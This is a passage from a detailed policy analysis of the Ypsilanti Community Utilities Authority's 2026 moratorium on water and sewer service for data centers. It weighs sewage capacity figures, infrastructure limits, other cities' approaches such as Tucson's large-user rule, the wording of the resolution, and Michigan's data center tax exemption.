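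The bills also understate what reaches the plant. Meters in the sewers measure the flow from contract communities, but YCUA seems to bill most homes in the city and Ypsilanti Township by how much drinking water they use. Rain that leaks into those homes' sewers isn't billed, so the plant's average flow is probably somewhat above 21 mgd.

A monthly average is a poor guide to the worst day of the month, and the commissioners' packet did not include a figure for that day when they voted. The same afternoon, the board also took up a separate plan to borrow from the state's revolving fund for sewer and treatment work. Such a plan is a natural place to look for peak flows and permit limits, but the packet left it out and included only the resolution adopting it, which mentions four improvements for the next fiscal year.

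Cooling towers discharge the most in hot, dry spells, so they would add little to these peaks unless a thunderstorm came during a heat wave.

### How much of the spare capacity the data centers would take

The table below compares the sewage the projects might produce with the unallocated capacity, using both ends of Blackburn's estimate. The demand figures and return shares are the disputed ones, and all flows are daily averages.

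| Water supplied | Return share | Sewage | Share of 5 mgd spare | Share of 4 mgd spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-M 0.5 mgd + Thor 3 mgd | 50% | 1.75 mgd | 35% | 44% |
| U-M 0.5 mgd + Thor 3 mgd | 30% | 1.05 mgd | 21% | 26% |
| U-M 0.5 mgd + Thor 3 mgd | 20% | 0.70 mgd | 14% | 18% |
| U-M 0.5 mgd + Thor 1 mgd | 50% | 0.75 mgd | 15% | 19% |
| U-M 0.5 mgd + Thor 1 mgd | 20% | 0.30 mgd | 6% | 8% |
| U-M alone, 0.5 mgd | 50% | 0.25 mgd | 5% | 6% |
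| One center at 5 mgd | 100% | 5.00 mgd | 100% | 125% |
| Two centers at 5 mgd each | 50% | 5.00 mgd | 100% | 125% |
| Two centers at 5 mgd each | 25% | 2.50 mgd | 50% | 63% |

Stumbo's warning that two large data centers could use up the capacity is wrong about the two proposed. They would leave more than half of the spare capacity unused, even assuming the highest published demand, the highest plausible share of water returned to the sewer, and the lower estimate of spare capacity. Her warning would be right about two centers using 5 mgd each, the size in YCUA's resolution, if half the water returned to the sewer. She may have had something like that in mind, since YCUA was getting inquiries from other data centers at the time, but nobody has named a project of that size in YCUA's territory.

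Winters went further and told Bridge Michigan that two large facilities could stop all other building in the township until YCUA expanded the plant. If the projects took 1.75 of the 4 mgd, the remaining 2.25 mgd would serve about 22,500 people, at a cautious 100 gallons of sewage per person a day. The regional planning agency expects the city and Ypsilanti Township together to gain about 7,600 people between 2020 and 2045. On those numbers, housing would not run out of sewer capacity.

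His fear is more reasonable if the neighboring townships need the unallocated capacity too. YCUA's 2024 plan forecasts that the whole water service area will grow by about 39,000 people over the same period. At 100 gallons a day each, they would produce 3.9 mgd of sewage, which would use up nearly all of a 4 mgd surplus before any data center opened. But Pittsfield, Augusta and Superior townships have their own contracts and may already have reserved room for much of that growth. The answer again depends on how much of each community's allocation is still unused.

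### Pipes and pump stations

A sewage plant can have plenty of room while a pipe leading to it is full. Sewage runs downhill through a pipe to a low point, where a pump station lifts it into the next stretch. Engineers size each pipe and station for the customers upstream of it, and they normally rate a station's capacity with its largest pump out of service. One big new customer near the end of a line can overload every pipe and station between its site and the main sewers, even if its flow is small compared with the plant's.

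Augusta Township, for example, sent YCUA an average of only 0.26 mgd of sewage from September through March. If Thor's project took 3 mgd of water and returned half as sewage, it would add 1.5 mgd, nearly six times what the township sends now. If it took 1 mgd and returned 25%, it would roughly double the township's flow. The added sewage would be only 3% of the treatment plant's rated capacity in the first case and 0.5% in the second, but pipes built for Augusta's present customers might well need replacing. Some of those pipes belong to the township, not YCUA.

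U-M's computing center would add a small sewer flow, 0.1 to 0.25 mgd, but its water demand would be large for a single site. It would use 347 gallons a minute, slightly more than the 2018 water plan gives for all of Augusta Township. The biggest retail customer in the plan, Eastern Michigan University, used an average of 233. The mains may be able to carry the center's demand, because the plan's target for fighting a fire at an industrial site is 3,500 gallons a minute, but during a fire they would have to supply both the cooling system and the hoses.

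YCUA has been trying to rehabilitate the Textile Road booster station, which raises water pressure and stands on the same road as the 144 acres U-M controls. The 2018 plan put the cost of an upgrade at $1.07 million and the 2024 plan at $1.45 million. In March 2026 the utility was asking members of Congress for the money. If the station would serve the computing center, its pumps could be a tighter limit than GLWA's cap. In the rest of the system, engineers found in 2018 that almost all areas had good pressure and enough water for firefighting. But about a third of the pipe was cast iron, much of it old, and small dead-end mains left a few areas of the city short.

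Some of the sewers also have problems. YCUA is running a pilot program that pays half the cost, up to $3,000, of a valve that stops sewage from backing up into a basement when the sewer outside is overfull. In March 2026 the board approved an application for a state grant of up to $450,000 to extend the program. The program suggests that local pipes can fill while the plant has room, but it doesn't prove that any sewer is too small, because roots and blockages also cause backups.

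YCUA has borrowed to replace or improve the plant's electrical switchgear, aeration blowers, ultraviolet disinfection channels and grit-removal equipment. The incinerator, which burns the solids left over from treatment, was out of service in March because a blower motor with no backup had failed. The plant may still be able to treat its rated 51.2 mgd, since an incinerator outage mostly changes where the solids go, and cooling-tower water would add few solids. But the rating assumes working equipment, so any new estimate of spare capacity should allow for breakdowns.

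U-M's lawyer told YCUA that state law allows limits on service only for water quality or "documented capacity constraints, neither of which exist here". Whatever the law says, the claim that neither exists is close to right for the treatment plant and the regional water supply, at least for U-M's own project. That project would take at most 5 or 6% of the unallocated sewage capacity. The claim is too confident about the pipes and pump stations, which could lack room even if the plant has spare capacity. YCUA's board had no better basis for claiming a shortage. It wrote in its resolution that the utility "needs to demonstrate" that its infrastructure can meet the demand, which implies that the board did not yet know whether it could.

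### What the 2018 wastewater plan cannot settle

YCUA's 2018 wastewater master plan can't account for either project, because U-M's regents didn't approve the first land purchase until 2024. It also has no data on how much of its allocation each community uses today, or on how the sewers have performed in storms since 2018.

The wastewater plan's forecasting method may be a bigger problem than its date. The companion water plan from 2018 forecast demand by multiplying population by water use per person, about 89 gallons a day in the city and 75 in the township. That method works well for subdivisions but misses a customer that uses as much water as thousands of people while having almost no residents or workers. If the wastewater plan used the same method, updating it would take more than new population figures.

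The population forecasts have changed too. In 2018 the engineers assumed that the communities buying water from YCUA would grow at about the same rate as Ypsilanti Township, which was 11% over 20 years. Newer forecasts still show the township growing by 11% between 2020 and 2045, but they show Pittsfield growing by a third and Augusta, where Thor wants to build, by 75%. YCUA nevertheless kept the old forecast of a 10% increase in water demand in its 2024 plan, reasoning that demand hadn't risen since 2018. That forecast was reasonable for deciding which mains to replace first, but it is a weak basis for promising millions of gallons a day to a new customer.

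## Choosing between a pause, conditions and a refusal

U-M's computing center would take at most 5 or 6% of YCUA's unallocated sewage capacity, yet YCUA paused every data center request for a year. It had other options, and the table compares the main ways a utility can respond to a very large request. The legal column is only a rough guide because the duty to serve varies by state.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs | Legal exposure | When it fits |
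|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve under ordinary rules | Equal treatment of applicants, and income from new sales | Little at first, but existing customers may pay later for bigger pipes | Low | The request is small beside the spare capacity of every pipe, pump and plant it would use |
| Serve with conditions | Existing customers' bills and their supply on peak days | Negotiation, metering and enforcement | Low, if the conditions follow from the cost or limits of serving that customer | The system could serve the project after upgrades, or within a cap |
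| Require special approval above a size threshold | The chance to examine a request before committing | Staff time, and uncertainty for applicants | Moderate, and higher if the criteria are vague | Large requests will probably keep coming |
| Pause all such requests | Capacity that the utility has not yet promised or measured | Delay for every applicant, including harmless ones | Moderate to high; an end date and a real study help | The utility might commit itself before it has the facts |
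| Refuse one project | Capacity for other customers | Lost sales, and no say in what the developer does instead | High, unless the applicant has no claim to service | Upgrades cannot cure a documented shortage, or the site is outside the utility's territory |

### Tucson's refusal of Project Blue

Tucson, Arizona, went from ordinary rules to a refusal and then to a rule requiring special approval within a few weeks in 2025. Until that August, a company with zoning approval could use almost unlimited city water (The Copper Courier, 2025). Such rules work well when new customers are shops and subdivisions, but with a very large customer, the utility may learn what it has to build only after other officials have approved the project.

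Tucson changed its mind because of Project Blue, a data center campus that the developer Beale Infrastructure planned on 290 acres. It would have used about 6% of the city's reclaimed water and 1% of its total supply, according to the Arizona Daily Star, so Tucson could physically have served it. Beale also offered generous conditions. The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) lists a major expansion of the reclaimed water system at the project's expense and replenishment of all the water the project consumed. The city council still voted 7-0 against the project.

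The council probably ran little legal risk, because the land lay outside the city limits. Pima County had rezoned it in June 2025 and agreed to sell it to Beale, but only if the city annexed it, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page. Annexation would have allowed the site to get both drinking and reclaimed water, as KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations* (2025) explained. By declining to annex the land, the council avoided turning away a customer in its own territory. YCUA can't do the same with U-M, whose land is inside one of the two communities that founded the utility.

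Beale went ahead without the city. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that the site now has its own wells, with state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year (about 86,000 gallons a day), and that Beale could complete the first phase by the end of 2028. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, has put a data center's usual demand at about nine times that amount. The refusal therefore seems to have pushed Beale to a design that uses much less water, unless the company plans to seek more permits for later phases.

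But the city gave up the reclaimed water expansion, the replenishment and the water sales, and it has no service contract that could limit the pumping. Romero has complained that the project's water "is coming from our aquifer". The city also had to enforce its refusal. Its water department revoked a construction meter on April 24, 2026, after finding that a contractor had used two acre-feet of city water (about 650,000 gallons) at the site, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*.

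A private developer would have a stronger reason than a public university to stay on public water. Michigan's tax break on data center construction and equipment requires a hookup to a municipal water system, according to Bridge Michigan, so Thor could lose the break if it relied on wells. U-M probably doesn't need the break, since public universities generally don't pay sales tax. A refusal by YCUA might therefore put more pressure on Thor than on U-M, whose project Ypsilanti Township most wants to stop.

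### Tucson's rule for large water users

On August 19, 2025, 13 days after telling staff to prepare it, Tucson's council adopted a rule for future applicants. The City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025) requires new customers who expect to use an average of at least 10,000 hundred cubic feet of water a month, or about 246,000 gallons a day, to submit a conservation plan and estimates of their daily, monthly and annual demand. The rule also covers existing customers who want a larger meter for that much water. The water director reviews each application, and then the mayor and council vote on it in a regular session. An approved plan becomes a binding contract.

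The threshold depends only on how much water a customer uses, so a data center and a bottling plant with the same demand get the same treatment. YCUA's moratorium applies only to computing facilities, which is why U-M could call it discriminatory. Some of Tucson's approval criteria concern water, such as whether the use fits the city's resources and whether reclaimed water would cover 30% of it, or as much as the director thinks practical. Others concern whether the applicant brings enough economic benefit and supports a "key industry". A utility with a duty to serve would find the economic criteria hard to defend, because they have little to do with its ability to deliver water.

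A large user in Tucson may not use more than 120% of its approved amount of water in any year. Fines can reach twice the charges for the excess water on a first violation and 20 times on a fourth, and the director may suspend service. Council member Paul Cunningham still objected in 2026 that breaking the cap has no automatic consequence. In *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, which collects policies from 17 public guides, Jackson and Bernard (2026) consider small fines ineffective against companies this rich and suggest that the threat of a water shutoff may work better.

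The threshold and the cap both use yearly averages, which suit a desert city worried about its total supply. They would work poorly for YCUA because its limits apply to the day of highest demand. Tucson's rule would not cover the planned Wisconsin data center that needs a lot of water only in hot weather. A Michigan version should measure peak-day water use and set a separate threshold for sewage.

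The rule produced no applications in its first year. Large users may have stayed away, or the threshold may have been too high to apply to anyone. Only 15 of Tucson's existing customers use more than 10,000 hundred cubic feet a month, and 56 use at least 2,500, according to public hearing figures reported in Tucson Daily Brief's *Tucson council lowers water-use trigger for big users in 4-3 vote* (2026). At that meeting, on September 22, 2026, the council cut the threshold to 8,500 hundred cubic feet, closed a loophole that had let customers stay under the limit by splitting their service among several meters, and asked staff to draft a requirement for conservation plans from anyone using more than 5,000 hundred cubic feet.

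Residents wanted much stricter rules. *Tucson City Council tightens large water user rules slightly* (Casanova, 2026) reports that they demanded a threshold of 2,500, two gallons saved or replenished for each gallon used, and a pause on new large users in extreme drought. Watershed Management Group, the local nonprofit behind much of this campaign, had good reason for urgency. Its *Urgent Revisions Needed for the Large Quantity Water Users Ordinance* cited a federal plan of July 31 that could cut Arizona's share of the Colorado River by up to 40%. Romero replied that the existing threshold already covered data centers, which she said use 32,000 hundred cubic feet a month.

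She is right about conventional data centers, but the threshold matters a great deal for those that use less water. The next table applies four possible thresholds to the U-M computing center's average water use (both the university's 2026 figure and YCUA's lower 2025 figure) and to Project Blue's permitted pumping.

| Monthly threshold (hundred cubic feet) | Gallons a day | U-M at 500,000 gallons a day | U-M at 200,000 | Project Blue at 86,000 |
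|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (residents' demand) | 61,000 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5,000 (proposed for conservation plans) | 123,000 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 8,500 (Tucson since September 2026) | 209,000 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10,000 (Tucson's original rule) | 246,000 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If Project Blue asked the city today for as much water as it is now allowed to pump, it would not need the council's approval as a large user. That would surprise many of the people who fought the project. It is defensible if the rule is meant to protect the water supply, but a water rule is a poor way to stop a data center that uses little water.

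YCUA could have adopted an interim version of Tucson's rule in April 2026. Applicants would have had to document their demand, and any very large commitment would then have needed the board's approval. This would have protected the same spare capacity as a moratorium, and it would probably have been safer in court because applicants could still have won approval. One argument for the moratorium is that the board would otherwise have been judging applications with outdated capacity studies. Another is that Tucson wrote its rule in a hurry and had to fix it, and gathered a group of 42 stakeholders only after adopting it. Still, a board can postpone a decision on one application until it has the facts, without suspending all of them.

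### Serving a project with conditions

The Warrior River Water Authority in Alabama had a stronger capacity argument for refusing service than Tucson or YCUA, but it did not refuse. The developer of a data center campus in Bessemer, near Birmingham, asked it for 2 mgd. The authority can supply about 6 mgd in total, according to Inside Climate News' *Water Utility Says It Can’t Meet Demand for Alabama Data Center*. The campus would need about a third of that capacity, part of which already serves other customers. By comparison, U-M's 0.5 mgd is about 2% of what YCUA may take from its regional supplier on the busiest day.

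The authority's general manager wrote to the developer's engineers that the mains beside the site could supply some water, "but not at the requested demand". Full service would need "significant upgrades", which would take time. The developer would also have to sign agreements ensuring that its water use matched both its request and the authority's spending on new infrastructure. The authority needed no new law to respond this way, and any utility should be able to defend a similar response if its engineering is sound.

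The demand for a usage agreement addresses a risk that people in Ypsilanti have discussed less than a shortage, which is that a utility builds capacity for a large customer that never uses it, and everyone else has to pay. U-M's change of plan shows how easily this could happen. If YCUA had enlarged its mains for 500,000 gallons a day and U-M had then chosen a dry system, the new capacity would have had no buyer. A minimum bill, which the customer pays whether or not it takes the water, would move that risk to the university.

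The letter did not stop the Bessemer project, which the city council approved in November 2025 (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). The campus was still only a proposal in mid-2026. A city can approve the use of land before anyone knows where the water will come from, and Bessemer officials had promised to keep the details secret. Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records* describes a secrecy agreement that took effect in February 2025 and was amended a year later. Residents first learned of the 2 mgd request from the water authority's letter. Jackson and Bernard recommend banning such agreements, and Tucson's ordinance makes every large user's application a public record. A utility would be wise to make applications public too, since its customers can't judge a condition without knowing the demand behind it.

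Utilities and their critics largely agree on who should pay. The California Water Association, which represents the state's regulated water companies, argues in *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* that developers should bear the full cost of the infrastructure and capacity they need, including investments that later go unused, and that the infrastructure should be ready before service begins. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise asks cities to charge each data center 100% of the estimated cost in *Require Data Centers to Pay for All Upfront Infrastructure Costs*. Electricity regulators are moving the same way. The Delaware Public Service Commission (2025) opened a case on a special tariff for very large electricity users, to keep their costs off other customers' bills, and paused their grid connections in the meantime.

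Recycled water is another common condition. In Phoenix, new customers who expect to use more than 500,000 gallons a day must meet at least 30% of their consumptive demand with recycled or conserved water, according to In Business Phoenix's *Phoenix City Council Passes Large Water User Ordinance*. U-M's announced demand is exactly 500,000 gallons a day, which shows how easily an applicant could avoid such a rule by slightly lowering its estimate.

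A service authority in Virginia also encouraged the use of recycled water by offering a data center developer free treated wastewater for cooling, plus 100,000 gallons a day of drinking water at the industrial rate. If the first building doesn't connect within seven years, the developer gets only whatever drinking water is available. A deadline like this keeps an unbuilt project from reserving capacity indefinitely. News on the Neck, in *GM: Service Authority would offer data center cooling supply at no charge*, quotes the general manager as saying that 100,000 gallons is about one-tenth of 1% of the local system's capacity. That would imply a capacity of 100 mgd, more than four times YCUA's contract limit. This is hard to believe for a small rural system, so he or the reporter probably misplaced a decimal point.

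The offer of free wastewater might suit YCUA, which treats far more sewage than any data center in its territory would need for cooling. Someone would still have to pay for a pipe from the plant.

The AI Now Institute's *Require Submission of a Water-Conservation Plan* also lists closed-loop cooling among the measures a city could require. That condition is weak on its own because it may apply to only the first stage of cooling. A cap on the gallons of water used on a peak day would be clearer and easier to meter, and it would let the operator choose the cooling system.

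### Pausing every large request

A pause makes most sense when requests arrive faster than a utility can work out what serving them would cost. An early example was the public utility district in Chelan County, Washington, a local government body that sells electricity. Its commissioners stopped taking large applications because server farms had requested so much power that they threatened the business model the district used to keep rates low, according to Pratt in *PUD imposes moratorium amid boom in power requests for data centers*. The district's concern was at least as much about money as about physical capacity.

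The Chelan board wanted to use the delay to develop a new rate class for customers with loads of 1 megawatt or more that use a lot of electricity per square foot of floor. Clearing Up (2015), an energy newsletter, reported that the board was considering three models but had not chosen one by mid-June. The board was due to review the moratorium in July and could extend it. Okanogan County's public utility district, also in Washington, extended its own moratorium by two months while staff worked on rates and agreements, according to Okanogan PUD. A moratorium with a 12-month limit may last longer than that, especially if the utility has yet to hire its consultants.

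Chelan later paused applications again, this time from cryptocurrency miners. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Pauses Cryptocurrency Applications* reports 19 pending applications for up to 5 megawatts each, with a combined average load of about 16.3 megawatts. The commissioners let approved applicants go ahead if they had paid their fees. That exemption was fair, and it gave the applicants with the strongest legal case no reason to sue.

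A cap can achieve some of what a pause does. Grant County's public utility district, also in Washington, decided to limit the growth of data center demand while it added transmission lines, as Government Technology's *Grant County, Wash., Utility to Cap Data Center Electricity* describes. YCUA could have offered data centers, say, 1 mgd of its 4 to 5 mgd of unallocated sewage capacity and considered applications up to that total. At a 50% return share, U-M and Thor would together fit within that cap if the older estimate of Thor's demand is right, but not if the newer one is, so YCUA would have had a reason to ask Thor which estimate was correct.

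Seattle combined a pause with conditions. Its city council banned new data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly 20 megawatts, for one year. The city-owned electric utility also adopted a policy for large data center loads as part of its July 2026 rate ordinance, according to Seattle City Light (2026). Terms for serving these loads are therefore in force while the council studies the wider effects.

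Avista, a private electric utility based in Spokane, Washington, took the less formal step of pausing negotiations over a single 500-megawatt request after residents objected. It said it wanted more time to evaluate large data center requests and plan with government agencies, according to The Energy Mag's *Avista Pauses Talks Over 500 MW Data Center Power Request* (2026). Avista and the applicant were at an early stage of talks and had signed only a memorandum of understanding. Pausing a negotiation is legally easier than adopting a ban, but it gives other applicants no rule to rely on.

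Two Texas cases show the legal risk of pausing development without clear authority. In February 2026 Hays County considered a 30-day halt to development permits for industrial projects that would use more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. Officials avoided the word "moratorium", which carries legal risk in Texas, but the county's attorneys still warned that the county would almost certainly be sued and lose. The commissioners shelved the idea, as The Real Deal (2026) reported. In Hood County, a state senator asked the attorney general to investigate counties that passed moratoriums, and the commissioners voted down a proposed moratorium there.

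Hill County did pass a moratorium. Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state has no good test case on whether counties may do this. But he thought Hill County stood on "good grounds" because its moratorium had an end date and the commissioners had explained why they needed to study risks to health and safety. Counties and utilities draw on different powers, so we can't predict from these cases how a Michigan court would treat YCUA, but Paterson's reasoning probably applies more widely. YCUA's board listed the studies, which helps its case, though a pause of "at least" 12 months is a less definite limit than a fixed end date.

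The evidence on capacity alone supported conditions more strongly than a blanket pause in Ypsilanti, because YCUA could have examined the doubts about pipes, pumps and Thor's demand as it reviewed each application. Inquiries from other developers make the pause easier to defend, since several commitments in quick succession could have used up capacity that YCUA had not yet measured properly.

### How zoning moratoriums differ

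Most data center moratoriums in the United States come from local governments using their power over land use. Communities in at least 14 states had enacted temporary pauses by about the spring of 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. The number of states is probably higher now. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, has since adopted an 18-month pause for data centers that need at least 25 megawatts, S&P Global (2026) reported.

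New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* explains that the governor's order places a one-year halt on discretionary environmental permits for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. The order therefore works through environmental permits, not zoning or utility service.

These thresholds are based on electricity use, so they apply to a data center however it cools its servers. The U-M computing center would exceed both at its full 100 megawatts, even with a dry cooling system that needed almost nothing from YCUA. Zoning can also address noise, lighting and the distance from homes, which are mostly outside a water utility's role. But local zoning doesn't bind U-M, which still needs water and sewer service from YCUA.

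A developer can sometimes get around a utility by using its own wells, as Beale did in Tucson, but it still needs permission to build. Pima County, which had rezoned the land for Project Blue, passed a 120-day moratorium on September 22, 2026, the same evening Tucson revised its water rule. *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium* (Cree, 2026) gives public health and revisions to the zoning code as the reasons. For a site outside the city that doesn't need city water, the county's decision matters more than any action by Tucson's water department.

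Bridge Michigan describes Ypsilanti as "believed to be the first" community in the state to demand more time to study what data centers would do to its wastewater system. It does not say who believes this or how anyone checked. The claim is plausible, because other Michigan communities have mostly fought data centers through zoning and general moratoriums, and the cases from Arizona, Alabama and Washington were about drinking water or electricity. But an earlier pause by a small sewer authority could easily have escaped notice. The claim is also narrow, since American suburbs were halting new sewer connections at overloaded plants decades before anyone proposed a hyperscale data center, and Chelan's utility had paused service to server farms by 2015.

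## What the moratorium resolution says

Resolution 26-08 is five pages long, about half of it preamble, and has nine numbered clauses. The version in YCUA's April 22 packet is a draft, with blank lines for the mover's name and the votes. If the board amended it before voting, the minutes would record the change. After the vote, The Sun Times News listed the same types of facilities and prohibited actions as the draft, and local news accounts don't mention an amendment, so the board probably adopted the draft as written. However, the newspaper took some of its details from the packet, so its account is only partly independent.

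### Which facilities it covers

Clause 1 lists four kinds of facility: hyperscale data centers, mid-sized data centers, computing facilities for artificial intelligence, and high-performance computational centers. The resolution defines none of these and sets no threshold in megawatts, gallons or square feet. The white paper behind the resolution classifies data centers by who uses them, so it has no "mid-sized" category.

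The resolution doesn't name a project either, but its fourth category is almost the university's own description of the U-M computing center, a "high-performance computing facility". U-M's denial that it is building a data center therefore doesn't exempt the project. Thor's project would count as hyperscale or mid-sized, and the moratorium covers both.

It is harder to tell whether the moratorium covers smaller facilities. If Eastern Michigan University, already a large YCUA customer, put a 200-kilowatt computing cluster in an existing building, the cluster would use 1,000 to 2,400 gallons of water a day, as much as three to eight households. The low estimate is based on U-M's announced figures, which work out to 5,000 gallons a day per megawatt. The high estimate assumes a cooling tower that removes all the heat by evaporation, which would need about 11,750 gallons a day per megawatt at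 5 cycles of concentration. The cluster would need no new connection or reservation, so YCUA would have nothing to approve and the moratorium would probably never come up. If the cluster went into a new building, YCUA's staff would have to decide whether one room of computers makes the building a "center".

The board listed hyperscale and mid-sized data centers but not small ones, which implied that small ones are exempt. It didn't say where "small" ends, and it set no size limit for the artificial intelligence and high-performance categories. A 5-megawatt site that hosts company websites might therefore be exempt, while an identical building full of AI chips would not be, even if both used the same amount of water. With evaporative cooling, a 5-megawatt commercial site would use 25,000 to 59,000 gallons a day. At 5 cycles of concentration, it would return at most 12,000 gallons a day to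 the sewer, or 0.3% of the lower estimate of unallocated capacity.

The moratorium applies to data centers regardless of how they are cooled. If U-M builds a completely dry cooling system, it will still need a connection for restrooms and fire protection, which the resolution bars YCUA from approving. This effect of the resolution is the hardest to defend on capacity grounds.

The board could easily have borrowed a definition from Ypsilanti Township, which added "Data Center or Computing Center" to its zoning ordinance in December 2025. The township defined it as a facility "primarily used to house computer systems and associated components". Stumbo and Peterson both voted for the addition (Swanson, 2025, *2nd Reading of Resolution 2025-30*). The word "primarily" would have excluded the university cluster, since a teaching building with one computer room is used mainly for teaching. It would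 not have settled the 5-megawatt case, which requires a numerical threshold.

### What YCUA may not do

Clause 1 halts the "delivery, commitment, reservation, extension, or approval" of water and sewer services. Clause 2 gives examples: new connections, capacity reservations, commitments to expand infrastructure, and preliminary or conditional approvals. Clause 5 adds will-serve letters. The list covers even the earliest stages of a project, which makes sense because a developer that has spent money relying on a conditional letter is much harder to turn down later.

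The word "delivery" is too broad because, read literally, it would require YCUA to shut off any data center it already serves. All the examples in clause 2 concern new service or new promises, and nobody in Ypsilanti has proposed a shutoff, so the board presumably meant only new customers. Adding "new" to clause 1 would have removed the doubt. The board also didn't address temporary water for construction, an issue Tucson faced when a contractor used city water at the Project Blue site.

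YCUA can still answer questions, accept applications and review designs, because none of these commits it to anything. It could therefore use the pause to collect the facts about cooling and peak demand that it lacked in April.

Clause 5 bars infrastructure commitments to the four kinds of facility if those commitments could prejudice the studies. Blackburn's letter of April 16 left out the words limiting this to data centers, but his memo a day later included them. Without those words, an opponent could have called the planned work on the Textile Road booster station, which might serve U-M's site, a commitment that prejudged the studies. Under the narrower wording, YCUA can repair the station for its present customers, even if the repair would later help it serve U-M.

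The resolution has no exemption for harmless projects, no hardship procedure and no appeal. An applicant who disputes being classed as a data center can only ask the board to reconsider or go to court. The resolution also has no rule for applications already under way. When Chelan's utility district in Washington paused cryptocurrency requests, it let applicants continue if they had been approved and had paid.

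### How long it lasts

The moratorium covers sewer service as well as water and has an open end date, though most people know it as a 12-month ban. Michigan Public's headline called it a "12-month ban on supplying water", omitting both details. Planet Detroit more accurately described a 12-month moratorium that blocks service "while environmental and capacity studies are completed", but those two time limits would conflict if the studies took longer than a year.

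The conflict comes from the resolution itself. Clause 1 sets a moratorium of "not less than 12 months". Clause 3 keeps it in effect until YCUA completes six analyses, covering subjects from water supply to emergency response. Clause 5 then refers to "the 12-month moratorium period". There are at least three ways to fit these together:

| Reading | When the pause ends | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term, based on clause 5 | April 22, 2027, whether or not the studies are finished | It ignores "not less than" in clause 1 and the whole of clause 3 |
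| The later of two dates, based on clauses 1 and 3 | When the studies are complete, but no earlier than April 22, 2027 | Clause 5's "12-month" period has to mean the minimum |
| Two stages, with clause 5 expiring first | Clause 5 lapses on April 22, 2027, and the general bar continues until the studies are complete | Clauses 1 and 2 already bar nearly everything in clause 5, so its lapse would change little |

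The second reading is best because it gives every clause some effect. On that reading, the earliest end date is April 22, 2027, and there is no latest end date. The board could still vote to repeal or shorten the moratorium at any time.

Not everyone who voted seems to have read it that way. Commissioner Ichesco told the meeting, "We have a deadline—12 months," Meerschaert reported, which fits the fixed-term reading better. Blackburn's letter also mentions a 12-month period, without the words "not less than". Ichesco may have meant a deadline for the studies rather than for the moratorium, but the resolution sets none for the studies.

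It is also unclear when the studies count as "complete." The list of analyses in clause 3 is open-ended ("include but not limited to"), so the board could add another study in month eleven. Clause 4 requires peer review and comment, but the board didn't say whether a study is complete when the consultant delivers it or only after the review. The board also didn't assign anyone to declare the work finished. A utility acting in good faith could work with these terms, but applicants can't rely on them to plan.

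The resolution also does not specify what happens afterward. If the studies find plenty of capacity, the moratorium would end and YCUA would return to its ordinary rules, with no special rates or conditions for data centers unless the board had adopted some in the meantime.

### What YCUA promised in return

In clause 4, the board promised a "transparent and public process", independent experts "where appropriate", peer review, and quarterly updates. It didn't say who would choose the reviewers or whether YCUA must answer their criticisms.

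The updates would go to the public and to the governing bodies of the "Local Units", which the preamble defines as the City of Ypsilanti and Ypsilanti Township. In the letter, Blackburn had promised them to "our member communities", a phrase that could include the townships that buy service by contract. The resolution doesn't provide for direct updates to Augusta Township, where Thor wants to build, or to Canton, Plymouth and Northville, whose joint authority supplies most of the plant's billed sewage. Officials in these communities can read the public updates, but they have more at stake than the general public.

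Clauses 6 to 8 are arguments more than instructions. In clause 6, the board cites guidance from the American Water Works Association and the Water Environment Federation, a professional association for wastewater treatment, as "requiring" due diligence. Neither body regulates YCUA. The water association describes its white paper as a way to help utilities "better understand" data centers, and the resolution cites no specific federation publication. The paper supports studying each project, because it calls the effects of data centers "site-specific" and says site-specific analysis can give planners what they need. That advice supports reviewing each application at least as much as a general pause.

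In clause 8 the board says both founding governments support the resolution, but Blackburn's letter credits only the township with asking for it. The city had acted on its own. According to the minutes in the City of Ypsilanti's *Regular Council Meeting* (2026), on March 3 its council adopted a 60-day emergency moratorium on zoning permits and then the 365-day moratorium, each by 5 votes to 0 with two members absent. Those votes show sympathy for a pause, but neither was a request to withhold water.

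Clause 9 requires copies to be sent to the township and city boards, the governor, both U.S. senators, Congresswoman Dingell, two state legislators and the county board. The list omits both developers and Augusta Township. It makes more sense for a political protest, which here is mostly about taxes, than for a notice about utility service.

### Michigan's data center tax exemption

The resolution's title calls the moratorium a response to state tax incentives, which are also the subject of clause 7 and five of the preamble's 15 paragraphs. The main incentive dates from 2024. It exempts equipment and construction materials for large data centers from Michigan's 6% sales and use tax and took effect in April 2025, according to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption*.

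Michigan's *General Sales Tax Act* calls a facility that qualifies for its tax exemption an "enterprise data center". Its owner must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that pay 150% or more of the regional median wage. The facility must also buy clean energy equal to 90% of its expected electricity use. The exemption normally runs through 2050, or through 2065 on certain redevelopment sites and former power plant sites. Michigan has a separate exemption, created in 2015 and also extended to 2050, for data centers that rent space to other companies.

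One of the conditions requires an enterprise data center, from the day it opens, to use water from a "municipal water system that has available capacity to serve the facility". An earlier version of the bill would have let a data center open without municipal water if it planned to convert within five years, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff. The stricter final law steers the largest projects toward utilities like YCUA.

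There is a case for requiring data centers to use municipal water. The Senate analysis records opponents' concern that heavy pumping could damage aquifers, and a utility supplied from the Great Lakes region's big water systems can usually absorb more demand than a group of wells. But For Love of Water (2026), a Michigan water advocacy group, says the condition raises questions for rural areas whose systems lack capacity or don't exist. The group also points out that the law encourages companies to save water but doesn't require them to do so, or to analyze or disclose their effect on water supplies.

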